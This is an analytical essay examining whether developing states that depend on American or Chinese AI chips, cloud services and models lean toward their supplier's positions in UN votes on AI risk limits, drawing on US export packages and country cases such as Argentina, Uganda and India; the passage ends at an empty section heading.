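# Developing states' dependence on American and Chinese AI and their positions on AI risk limits

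## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Most developing states buy their artificial intelligence from abroad, mainly from the United States and China. Firms in those two countries sell the chips, rent out computing power and train the leading models, and their governments often help finance the purchases. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Meanwhile, governments have started to vote at the United Nations on what AI may and may not do, and most of the states with a vote there are developing ones.

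The claim is that states that depend on the United States or China for their AI will lean towards their supplier's position when they vote on an AI limit. An AI limit is any international rule that restricts building or using AI because of its risks. If enough states lean this way, giving more of them a say would barely change where the limits are set. In this argument, the United States and China are the supplier states, and the states that rely on them are client states. "Client" here means customer and does not imply obedience.

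Argentina produces no advanced AI chips, trains none of the leading models and has no nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, demands that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. Argentina and the United States were among the nine states that voted against it on 1 December 2025. The following June, Argentina joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths.

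That vote may reflect dependence on an AI supplier, but it may also reflect a broader alignment with Washington. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Argentina, Israel and the United States were also the only three states at the same meeting to oppose a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which has no obvious connection to AI supply. A government that sides with Washington on most things will side with it on AI too, whoever sells it chips.

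### What a client state buys

The AI technology stack is the industry's term for the layers a user needs before AI does anything useful. Suppose a tax ministry wants an assistant that answers taxpayers' questions. The bottom layer is the chips, from a company such as Nvidia or Huawei. They sit in a data centre with its own power and cooling, and a cloud company rents out time on them. Data systems store and clean the ministry's records. A model turns a question into an answer, security tools control who has access, and the taxpayer sees only the application on top.

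The ministry may own some of these layers and rent others, and a supplier's hold on it depends heavily on the mix. A cloud company can close an account from another continent. Chips already installed in the capital keep working, at least until they need repairs or new software. An open-weight model is even harder to take back, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent. American export packages now offer most of the layers in a single sale. "Dependence on American AI" can therefore mean a subscription that lapses at the end of the month or a national data centre with a thirty-year life.

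### Who sets the limits today

A state's risk position is what it says, signs or votes for when the question is how strict AI limits should be. The most consequential limits under discussion are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, or of a stand-in for ability, at which extra safeguards or a ban apply. Negotiators can weaken a threshold by raising the level or by relaxing the safeguards or ban it triggers.

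The European Union sets its threshold by compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Under the AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough one because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The EU recently delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, but this doesn't affect the compute threshold.

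OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets its limit by what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. Other leading developers have similar policies, but each company writes its own, judges its own models against it and can rewrite it.

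American states have begun to require these company policies by law. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers of such models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the framework must include the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The developers choose these thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes much the same requirements.

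US federal rules are looser. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), China relies on algorithm filing and security assessments that the state can audit.

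No developing state drew any of these lines, and no international body has yet set a binding one. There has been no vote on a global capability threshold, so the claim can't be checked against how client states voted on one. The existing votes are on related questions, such as nuclear command, autonomous weapons and the UN's own role.

### Where developing states have a voice, and what it can bind

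Developing states have more of a voice on AI than they did. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) cites the Assembly president's count that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022.

Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, so a small client's vote counts as much as its supplier's. But the UN Charter gives the Assembly only the power to recommend, apart from internal matters such as the budget. In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly "demanded" human control, but the text places no legal duty on the world's nine nuclear-armed states, six of which voted against it. The Security Council can bind states against their will, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

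Some Assembly votes on AI are not about limits. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance over American and European objections. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing states together to discuss non-military AI. The full Assembly takes it up in December. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the next round of UN talks. Its abstention was about money and travel and does not indicate a position on AI risk.

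Those talks are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly created it in August 2025 for policy discussion and consensus-building (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), and it has no power to make law. At its creation, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing states, asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. All 193 members could attend the first session in Geneva in July 2026. A second follows in New York in May 2027, and no further sessions are currently mandated.

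States attend summits by invitation, and summit declarations are political promises. At Seoul in May 2024, the EU and ministers from 27 states, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, promised to work on identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any thresholds. More recent initiatives have divided between the two suppliers. The American-led Pax Silica declaration is nonbinding. Twenty-nine states have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but speakers at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw few clear commitments in it.

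That leaves treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The nearest prospect of one is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for years. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition in November from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether any future rules from the talks will be legally binding.

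### The argument in five premises

Put as an explicit argument, the claim needs all of the following:

1. Client states depend on a supplier state for layers of AI that they cannot quickly replace.
2. This dependence gives the supplier leverage, meaning the ability to change a client's conduct by offering, conditioning or withdrawing supply.
3. Suppliers use that leverage on risk positions.
4. Client states change their risk positions as a result.
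5. The changed positions leave thresholds about where they would have been had the clients had no say.

The first premise is easy to accept without enough scrutiny, because a state can import AI without being dependent in the required sense. Dependence requires lock-in, which is measured by the money, time and function a state would lose by switching to another supplier. A ministry that could switch models over a weekend is not dependent in this sense.

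Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if its threat to cut off the client is believable, and a supplier that carries out the threat loses the sale and may send the client to its rival. There is some sign that governments take the danger of being cut off seriously. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about continued access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Their worry supports the first two premises but has no bearing on the third, because the hold had nothing to do with how anyone voted.

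People tend to overlook the third premise. A supplier also wants things like minerals, military access, protection for its chips against smuggling, and contracts for its firms from its clients, so a vote in a forum that cannot bind anyone may be a low priority. Using leverage on a resolution also leaves the supplier with less for other things it may want later.

Premise four is about a change, so it requires some idea of how the client would have voted otherwise. Premise five depends on how the forum takes decisions and on what the suppliers want, which is not always the same thing. When the Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2025, the United States voted against and China abstained, so a client of both could not have matched both votes. The argument also does not require suppliers to favour loose limits. If one of them came to want strict limits, clients that followed it would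 help to pass them.

The argument depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about one in three. The argument can therefore be unlikely to hold even if each premise seems likely.

The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. Thresholds might stay the same even if every client state voted freely, because the Assembly cannot bind anyone or because companies write the thresholds that matter. So finding that wider participation has changed little so far would not be evidence that dependence is the reason.

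### Three kinds of agreement

When a client votes with its supplier, the roll call looks the same whatever the cause. Three quite different things may have happened.

The agreement may be coerced, meaning that the supplier made a threat or a conditional offer and the client would have voted differently without it. Coercion tends to leave evidence, such as a clause in a contract, a leaked cable, or a position that reverses soon after a minister's visit.

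Or the client may have anticipated pressure. Officials knew where the chips came from and decided, without being threatened, that the vote was not worth the risk. They would have voted the other way if they had bought their AI elsewhere or made their own. Such a decision leaves almost no evidence, and the officials may not fully admit their reason to themselves. The third premise is therefore stricter than the argument needs, because suppliers don't have to use their leverage if clients expect them to.

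Finally, the client may have wanted the same thing all along, and would then have voted the same way without any dependence. A government with few data centres can reasonably care more about getting AI than about restraining it, without any pressure from a supplier. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking is only suggestive, because it covers rich and poor governments together.

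Argentina's nuclear vote could be any of the three. Its vote on the Middle East text suggests a general closeness to Washington, which favours the last. The timing is weak evidence. Argentina joined Pax Silica more than six months after voting, so membership could have been a reward for the vote, Argentina could have voted in the hope of a reward, or both could have resulted separately from the same foreign policy.

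The right policy response depends on whether a state votes with its AI supplier out of fear or because it agrees. Cheaper alternatives to American and Chinese AI would free a state that votes out of fear, whether or not anyone has threatened it, but would not change the vote of a state that agrees.

### Who argues for it and who against

The economic core of the claim goes back at least to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over its trading partners through its power to interrupt trade, and that this influence is greater when the trade is harder for the partner to replace. His main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s.

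For AI, the closest argument is Okolo and Raji's in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). They describe a cycle in which states and companies with more resources extend their technical lead and use it to entrench their hold over governance, while poorer countries adopt systems built for other places. Their mechanism is exclusion and default standards, which differs from the one in the five premises, and they count the EU among the dominant powers because other countries copy its rules. They also don't share the claim's pessimism about participation. They want more of it, and they point to the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as a sign that developing countries can set their own priorities.

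Diplomats also make the charge. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that after the Second Committee vote, Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future free of dictates from certain states and corporations. Russia had written the draft, so Chumakov was not a neutral source. If he was right about why 79 states voted for it, those states had resisted the pressure, which counts against the fourth premise.

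Tran argues, on the other side, that the rivalry between the two supplier states gives the countries between them room to act. Neither power can reliably check the other's AI capabilities or promises, so a third country that both find credible can gain influence by certifying, auditing and translating between their rules. Such countries delay commitments, align with one side only on some issues, and broker common norms. Tran grants that staying out of both camps has become harder. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, and the theory covers only states with their own technical capacity. Zambia, which could not count on the money to take part in the next round of talks, is in a different position.

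## How far do developing states depend on American and Chinese AI?

The first premise is that client states rely on a supplier state for layers of AI that they cannot quickly replace. Nearly every developing state uses American or Chinese AI in some form, but how hard it would be to replace depends on the layer. Most of the available figures measure where machines are located, who owns them or who trained a model, so they only partly show how difficult replacement would be.

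### Chips

According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The remaining 10% is split among the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so developing countries other than China have only part of it.

The panel took these May 2025 numbers from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The shares are based on where the machines are located. Pilz and colleagues point out that people can use many of them remotely through cloud services, so a bank in Nairobi may be running its software on a computer in Virginia. The count also covers only the largest clusters that the researchers could find, so it would not include a ministry's rack of a few dozen chips.

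The research group Epoch AI has tracked AI chips through customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. But customs records are not fully reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Some of the computing power that appears to belong to developing countries may therefore be on its way to China.

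American companies design most of the chips, wherever they end up. The panel lists Nvidia among the firms that hold at least 80% of the world market for their step of the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a client that wanted to replace Nvidia with Huawei on a large scale would struggle to get enough chips. Most developing states therefore depend on the United States for chips, even if they buy everything else from China.

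### Data centres and cloud services

Few developing states host AI chips from a major cloud company. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a census by University of Oxford researchers, who checked the data-centre regions of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies. They found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, across 33 countries. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had hardware for running models but not for training them. The census left out smaller local companies, which may be important in their home markets.

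Poorer countries have little data-centre capacity of any kind. The figures below are from *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. The upper-middle-income group includes China.

| Country income group | Share of co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | Share of US cloud exports bought, 2023 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 14% |
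| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | under 0.1% | 0% |

The first column counts only co-location centres, which rent out space to many customers, so it leaves out the data centres that the largest cloud companies run for themselves. It covers ordinary computing as well as AI. The World Bank calls its findings indicative, because companies guard this information and countries have no common way of reporting it.

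The second column matters more for the argument about votes. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud exports, although Chinese providers have gained ground, especially in East Asia and the Pacific. So a low-income state that buys cloud services from abroad probably buys American ones. But low-income states together buy so little that their share rounds to zero. A state can get all its cloud services from one supplier and still run very little on them.

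A data centre on a state's own territory may also have a foreign operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, because they ran many of the largest. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, even counting projects inside China. Both countries have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, including data stored abroad, so each government can legally obtain data from the centres its companies operate in other states.

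China is the main supplier in some states, which the global averages do not show. Chinese operators clustered in a fairly small group of countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese but no American operators in eight countries, and American but no Chinese operators in 26. They stopped collecting data in 2024, relied on public reports and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also think they undercounted Chinese operators. The American lead is too large for these gaps to explain, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

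### Models, applications and staff

The UN panel counts 59 notable AI models produced by American institutions in 2025, 35 by Chinese ones and 13 by the rest of the world. The panel attributes these numbers to Stanford University's AI Index, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China. The United States and China are far ahead on either count. Neither count measures how much the models are used, and one popular model can matter more to a developing state than several that nobody there uses.

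Most states cannot respond by training a leading model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think smaller states can realistically control how they run models, where they use them and what happens to the data. States with this control can still lose access to the most capable models at short notice, as customers worldwide did with two American models in June 2026.

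AI applications leave the fewest records, because customs agencies don't track the use of online services such as ChatGPT. Revenue gives a rough idea of the balance between American and Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But these figures include sales in the firms' home countries and leave out free use, so they are a poor guide to which suppliers a developing state relies on.

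A shortage of skilled staff differs from the other shortages because foreign governments cannot cut off a country's engineers, although foreign companies can hire them. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share of the elite. The estimate is not specific to developing countries, and they also note that cities such as Bangalore, Lagos and São Paulo are becoming AI hubs. A shortage of engineers matters here mainly because it makes every other layer slower to replace.

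### What the Sovereign AI Index adds

Many governments have started projects to reduce their reliance on foreign AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these projects in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which excludes the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

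The August 2026 update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, covers 184 projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of these projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, which is probably an undercount because some sponsors have not named a chip maker. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, which could mean more independence or just less disclosure.

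Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign model, and 14 of the 25 that do so use Meta's Llama. The index lists about 63 model projects, and the rest either don't disclose a base model or were trained from scratch. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

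These figures are less informative about developing states than they look. CNAS counts each project once, whatever its size, so Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, counts the same as a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment. Lower- and middle-income countries such as Cambodia, Ghana and Nepal entered the index only in 2026, and 40% of the countries in it have a single project.

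The index also leaves out ordinary purchases, so a tax ministry that subscribes to a foreign assistant and builds nothing does not appear in it. The index therefore covers the governments that are trying hardest to become less dependent, and about half of their projects still have a known American partner. Governments that aren't trying may well be more dependent.

### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in usually builds up through decisions that each make sense at the time. Suppose the tax ministry builds its own assistant on rented Nvidia chips. Its programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The World Bank attributes Nvidia's lasting lead partly to CUDA, which offers developers a well-established set of tools. Code written for CUDA won't run unchanged on a Huawei chip, so switching would mean rewriting some of it and retesting all of it. If the programmers had instead only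 sent questions to a hosted model, they might have written no CUDA code and could switch much more easily.

Next, the ministry moves taxpayers' records into the same cloud. Cloud companies may charge customers for taking data out. If the charge were 8 cents a gigabyte, moving 500 terabytes would cost $40,000, which most ministries could afford. Replacing the cloud company's own databases, login systems and monitoring tools would probably cost much more, because a rival's versions work differently and programmers would have to rebuild any software that relies on the originals.

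A ministry's staff learn one AI system. The ministry writes its training courses, audit rules and job descriptions around that system, and other offices start to send their data in its format. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, says a tool becomes infrastructure at this point, when others have organised their work around it and replacing it would cause serious disruption. The cost of switching is then spread over several offices, and perhaps none of them knows the total.

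Contracts and loans can both discourage a ministry from changing suppliers. A ministry that leaves a five-year contract after two years may owe the remaining three years' fees. If it took out a loan for a data centre, it owes the repayments whether or not it switches, so the loan does not add to the cost of leaving. The loan will often affect the decision anyway, because a poor government can rarely pay for a second system while it is still paying for the first.

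Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to customers' worries about dependence by selling "sovereign" products that give a government more control over its machines and data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products often shift a government's dependence rather than end it. CNAS makes a similar point about national data centres, which replace reliance on American cloud companies with reliance on American chips. The government still depends on the United States, but it gains more than this suggests, because the chips already installed would give it years to adjust to a cut-off.

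### India, Uganda and Argentina

India is about as well placed as a developing state other than China can be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a lower-middle-income democracy with a large talent base and more than 1.4 billion citizens. CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects there, more than in any other country, and India is one of the few countries with working programmes in computing, models and data. In the first half of 2026 it added four infrastructure programmes, including one of its largest AI clusters. But CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. The danger for India is mostly a cut-off of chips, which would slow its growth long before it stopped existing services.

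Uganda, which the World Bank classed as a low-income country in 2025, belongs to the group whose purchases of American cloud services round to zero. The Oxford census found no AI cloud region there. Uganda has a government-backed model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its access to the model is fairly safe. Uganda has less AI to lose than India, but if it lost the computers that run the model, it would probably take much longer to replace them, because it has less money and fewer alternatives.

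Argentina is richer per person than India or Uganda, but none of the nine companies in the census had AI chips there. Its ministries and businesses can still use models that run in Brazil or the United States, though a foreign company could quickly cut off that access. A state that rents all its AI computing can therefore be easier to cut off than one that has borrowed to build a data centre. It can also find it easier to change suppliers, because it has no data centre to pay off and may be able to move to another company's model within weeks.

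### Does a light user have much to lose?

Lock-in by itself does not show how much a client could lose. If a supplier cuts off a service, the client can either replace it or go without, and it will presumably choose whichever costs less. Its loss is therefore

L = min(S, V),

where S is the full cost of switching, including time and lost function, and V is what the service would have been worth to the client. Suppose the tax assistant is worth $2 million to the ministry and replacing it would cost $5 million. The ministry would give it up and lose $2 million. Raising the switching cost to $50 million would make the ministry far more locked in, but it would not lose a dollar more.

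For most low-income states, V is probably small. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, which limits what a government can do with AI in public services. Few officials or citizens in such a state would miss AI if a supplier carried out a threat to withdraw it. The first premise is therefore weakest for some of the poorest states, even though they have the fewest alternatives.

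The loss could be much larger if the same cloud account also held other government services. A government may barely use AI but still keep its payroll, tax records and identity system with one foreign cloud company. If the supplier could credibly threaten the whole account, V would include all of those services. None of the AI figures above measures this exposure, and a government's ordinary cloud contracts may be a better guide to it than its AI projects.

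A supplier can also withhold AI that a state does not have yet. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, and Tanner and colleagues report that the UN Secretary-General called there for guaranteed access for developing countries. Providing a small amount of access can be cheap. The Cape Town centre, with a grant of about $4.2 million, aims to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. A supplier state could fund dozens of such centres for a small fraction of what Abu Dhabi's cloud cost, and could attach conditions to each one.

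A promise like that can give a supplier leverage even over a state that does not yet depend on its technology. A minister who hopes to open the country's first AI data centre next year may be more careful about offending the supplier than one whose ministry has rented American servers for a decade and could move to a competitor.

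## What do American AI export packages offer, and what do they ask in return?

The United States promises AI to other governments partly through a formal export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order's stated aims include getting other countries to adopt "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". Selling chips does not require customers to adopt American rules, so the mention of governance models is a reason to ask whether the programme could affect how client governments vote.

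### From an executive order to 33 packages

Trump asked for full-stack export packages, which combine the layers of the AI stack in one offer and can come with government financing and diplomatic support. The Commerce Department began inviting proposals on 1 April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium, or group of companies, to have an American leader and to cover all five layers of the stack that the call defines. At least 51% of the hardware's value normally had to come from the United States, though Commerce could accept less.

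Foreign companies could join the export packages within limits. In exceptional cases, the US Commerce Department would let a foreign company supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its home country. Under this exception, an Indian developer could supply its own closed model to India but not to Nepal.

Commerce had received 78 applications by the June deadline, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, by which time the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses instead of "AI".

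The products are more ordinary than the label "Super Intelligence" suggests. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes a package from Salesforce, a business-software company, that combines its cloud system, data-management tools, and AI agents running on its own and other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so for a company like this, the programme adds official backing to an existing business.

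### How a ministry would buy one

The Commerce Department calls the list of approved packages a "menu". Suppose the tax ministry from the earlier example wants its assistant. An American commercial diplomat shows officials the packages on offer for their region. The ministry chooses one and negotiates with the consortium over the price, the length of the contract and who will own the servers. The consortium has to offer all five layers, but the ministry doesn't have to buy them all.

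If the chips need an export licence, the consortium applies to Commerce for one. If the project needs a loan, Commerce can refer it to a federal lender, which uses its own credit standards. Companies with a specific buyer in mind can use a second route, which opened for applications on 30 November. Stan reports that this route covers single deals and does not require the full stack.

A designated package may get priority for introductions, licence reviews and referrals to lenders. But the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration doesn't guarantee an export licence or financing, so a ministry could choose a package and still not get the chips. The agency also doesn't promise that American officials will argue for the consortium offering that package over another.

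The Commerce Department generally sees a stronger case for packages aimed at markets where "U.S. engagement can materially influence decisions" between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A state that Chinese companies are courting therefore has some bargaining power, because it is likely to get more attention than a state with no alternative to American suppliers.

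### What federal support adds

The executive order lists financial tools from three agencies. The Export-Import Bank can make or guarantee loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical help and feasibility studies. The order creates no new fund, so the agencies must provide this support within the budgets Congress gives them.

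With a loan guarantee, the US government repays the lender if the borrower fails to, so the lender can charge less interest. Suppose a developing country's government borrows $100 million for a data centre and repays it in equal yearly instalments over ten years. Each instalment would be about $17.7 million at 12% interest and about $14.2 million at 7%. A guarantee that lowered the rate from 12% to 7% would save the borrower about $3.5 million a year, which could determine whether a poor country builds the data centre.

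A loan guarantee gives the United States most of its leverage before anyone signs. If American officials withhold the guarantee, they lose little more than the sale. Once the bank has paid out the loan, cancelling the guarantee would hurt the bank first, and the ministry's servers would keep running.

Export licences can give the United States leverage for longer, because a client that receives its chips in stages needs American approval more than once. Officials could delay a review without giving a reason. Designated packages come with faster reviews, which are valuable partly because ordinary reviews can be slow. A government that has waited months for chips may be reluctant to annoy the department reviewing its next order, even if nobody has threatened it, and there would be almost no evidence of this influence.

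### Deals outside the menu

Some states get their chips through direct agreements with Washington instead. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department has agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

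Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person, but it counts as a developing state in UN diplomacy because it belongs to the Group of 77. Its deal shows how a large investment can leave a client exposed. American companies could operate two-thirds of the chips, and under the schedule Qatar will be waiting for American deliveries for two more years. Qatar is hardly a typical client, though, because it can afford to look for other suppliers and the United States has other reasons to keep it friendly, including a large American air base there.

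American companies also build in developing states without a chip agreement of this kind. In October 2025 Google announced an investment of about $15 billion over five years in an AI data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. India attracted that investment because of its large market. Companies plan smaller investments in smaller markets. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. The export programme could matter most in places with neither a chip agreement nor such investment, where companies would not invest without a guarantee.

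### Security terms

American AI supply could come with conditions on security, the client's regulation, or the client's conduct in international bodies. The published documents are by far the most specific about security.

The Qatar deal contains "rigorous security requirements", including rules on "physical and remote access" to the chips. Data-centre operators must also check their customers' identities, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Under American export controls, a Chinese company may be unable to import an advanced chip but could rent time on the same chip in another country. A week before the deal, the bureau tightened its general rules with a measure meant to stop this, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new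 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule restricts sales of chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. A client that hoped to profit from renting out its American chips may therefore have to turn some customers away.

The export packages restrict the use of Chinese suppliers. A consortium "may not include members, subcontractors, or local implementation partners" that are based in a country of concern or under its majority control. In Ghana or Zambia, where Chinese companies operate data centres, an American consortium would have to host its package outside those centres. The Commerce Department also won't approve a consortium that uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which rules out the Qwen model used by Uganda's government-backed project. The call is less strict about hardware, requiring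 consortia to disclose products from companies based in or controlled by a country of concern.

These limits apply only to what is in the package. Uganda could buy an American package and keep running its Qwen model on other machines. A private contract might impose broader limits, but the call for proposals does not.

The United Arab Emirates has accepted broader terms. In May 2025 it agreed to an AI partnership with the United States, centred on a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet from that month, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

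Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, the main company behind Abu Dhabi's AI projects, told the *Financial Times* in late 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both American and Chinese partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that G42 offered the system as a blueprint for other countries.

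This is good evidence for the second premise, that dependence gives a supplier leverage. G42 gave up suppliers and volunteered for monitoring to keep its access to American technology. But the United States used that leverage to control where its chips went and whose equipment sat next to them. A government can want that control without caring how the UAE votes on a resolution.

The investment promises also suggest that rich and poor clients would offer different things in return. The UAE could offer to finance American data centres, and Qatar's chip deal followed an economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more. A low-income state cannot afford such investments. If Washington wanted something in return for subsidised AI, the state could offer mainly its minerals, its territory and its diplomatic support, including its votes. A poor client's vote is therefore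 more likely to be part of a deal than a rich one's, although the published deals contain no example of such a trade.

### Regulatory terms

The executive order makes the Secretary of State responsible for "supporting partner countries in fostering pro‑innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments". The order does not define "pro-innovation", but it does specify that these environments should be "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems". The secretary must also analyse foreign regulations that might make American products less competitive.

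Read literally, this is an instruction to an American official to help other governments. It places no duty on a buyer, and the later call for proposals sets no condition about a buyer's laws. But help from a supplier can be hard to refuse. Suppose a country is drafting an AI law while it waits to hear about a loan guarantee. An American adviser offers to review the draft and suggests removing a licensing requirement. Nobody has made the guarantee conditional on the change, but the minister may well think that refusing would hurt the country's chances of getting it.

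How far such advice would conflict with an AI limit depends on whether the limit applies to training or use. A rule about training mostly affects the few companies that build the largest models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A developing state could support it without making it harder for American companies to sell existing products there. But a rule about use, such as an international agreement that banned the release of models above some level of capability or required months of testing first, would directly delay the deployment that the order is meant to promote. American officials would have a commercial reason to oppose it as well as a strategic one.

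The instruction covers a client's domestic rules, not its votes at the UN, but the two are linked. A government that has written a light AI law with American help would look inconsistent if it then voted for strict international limits, and the officials who wrote the law might by then believe in it. Its vote would match Washington's, but the cause would be closer to persuasion than to pressure.

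### What the Joint Statement commits its signatories to

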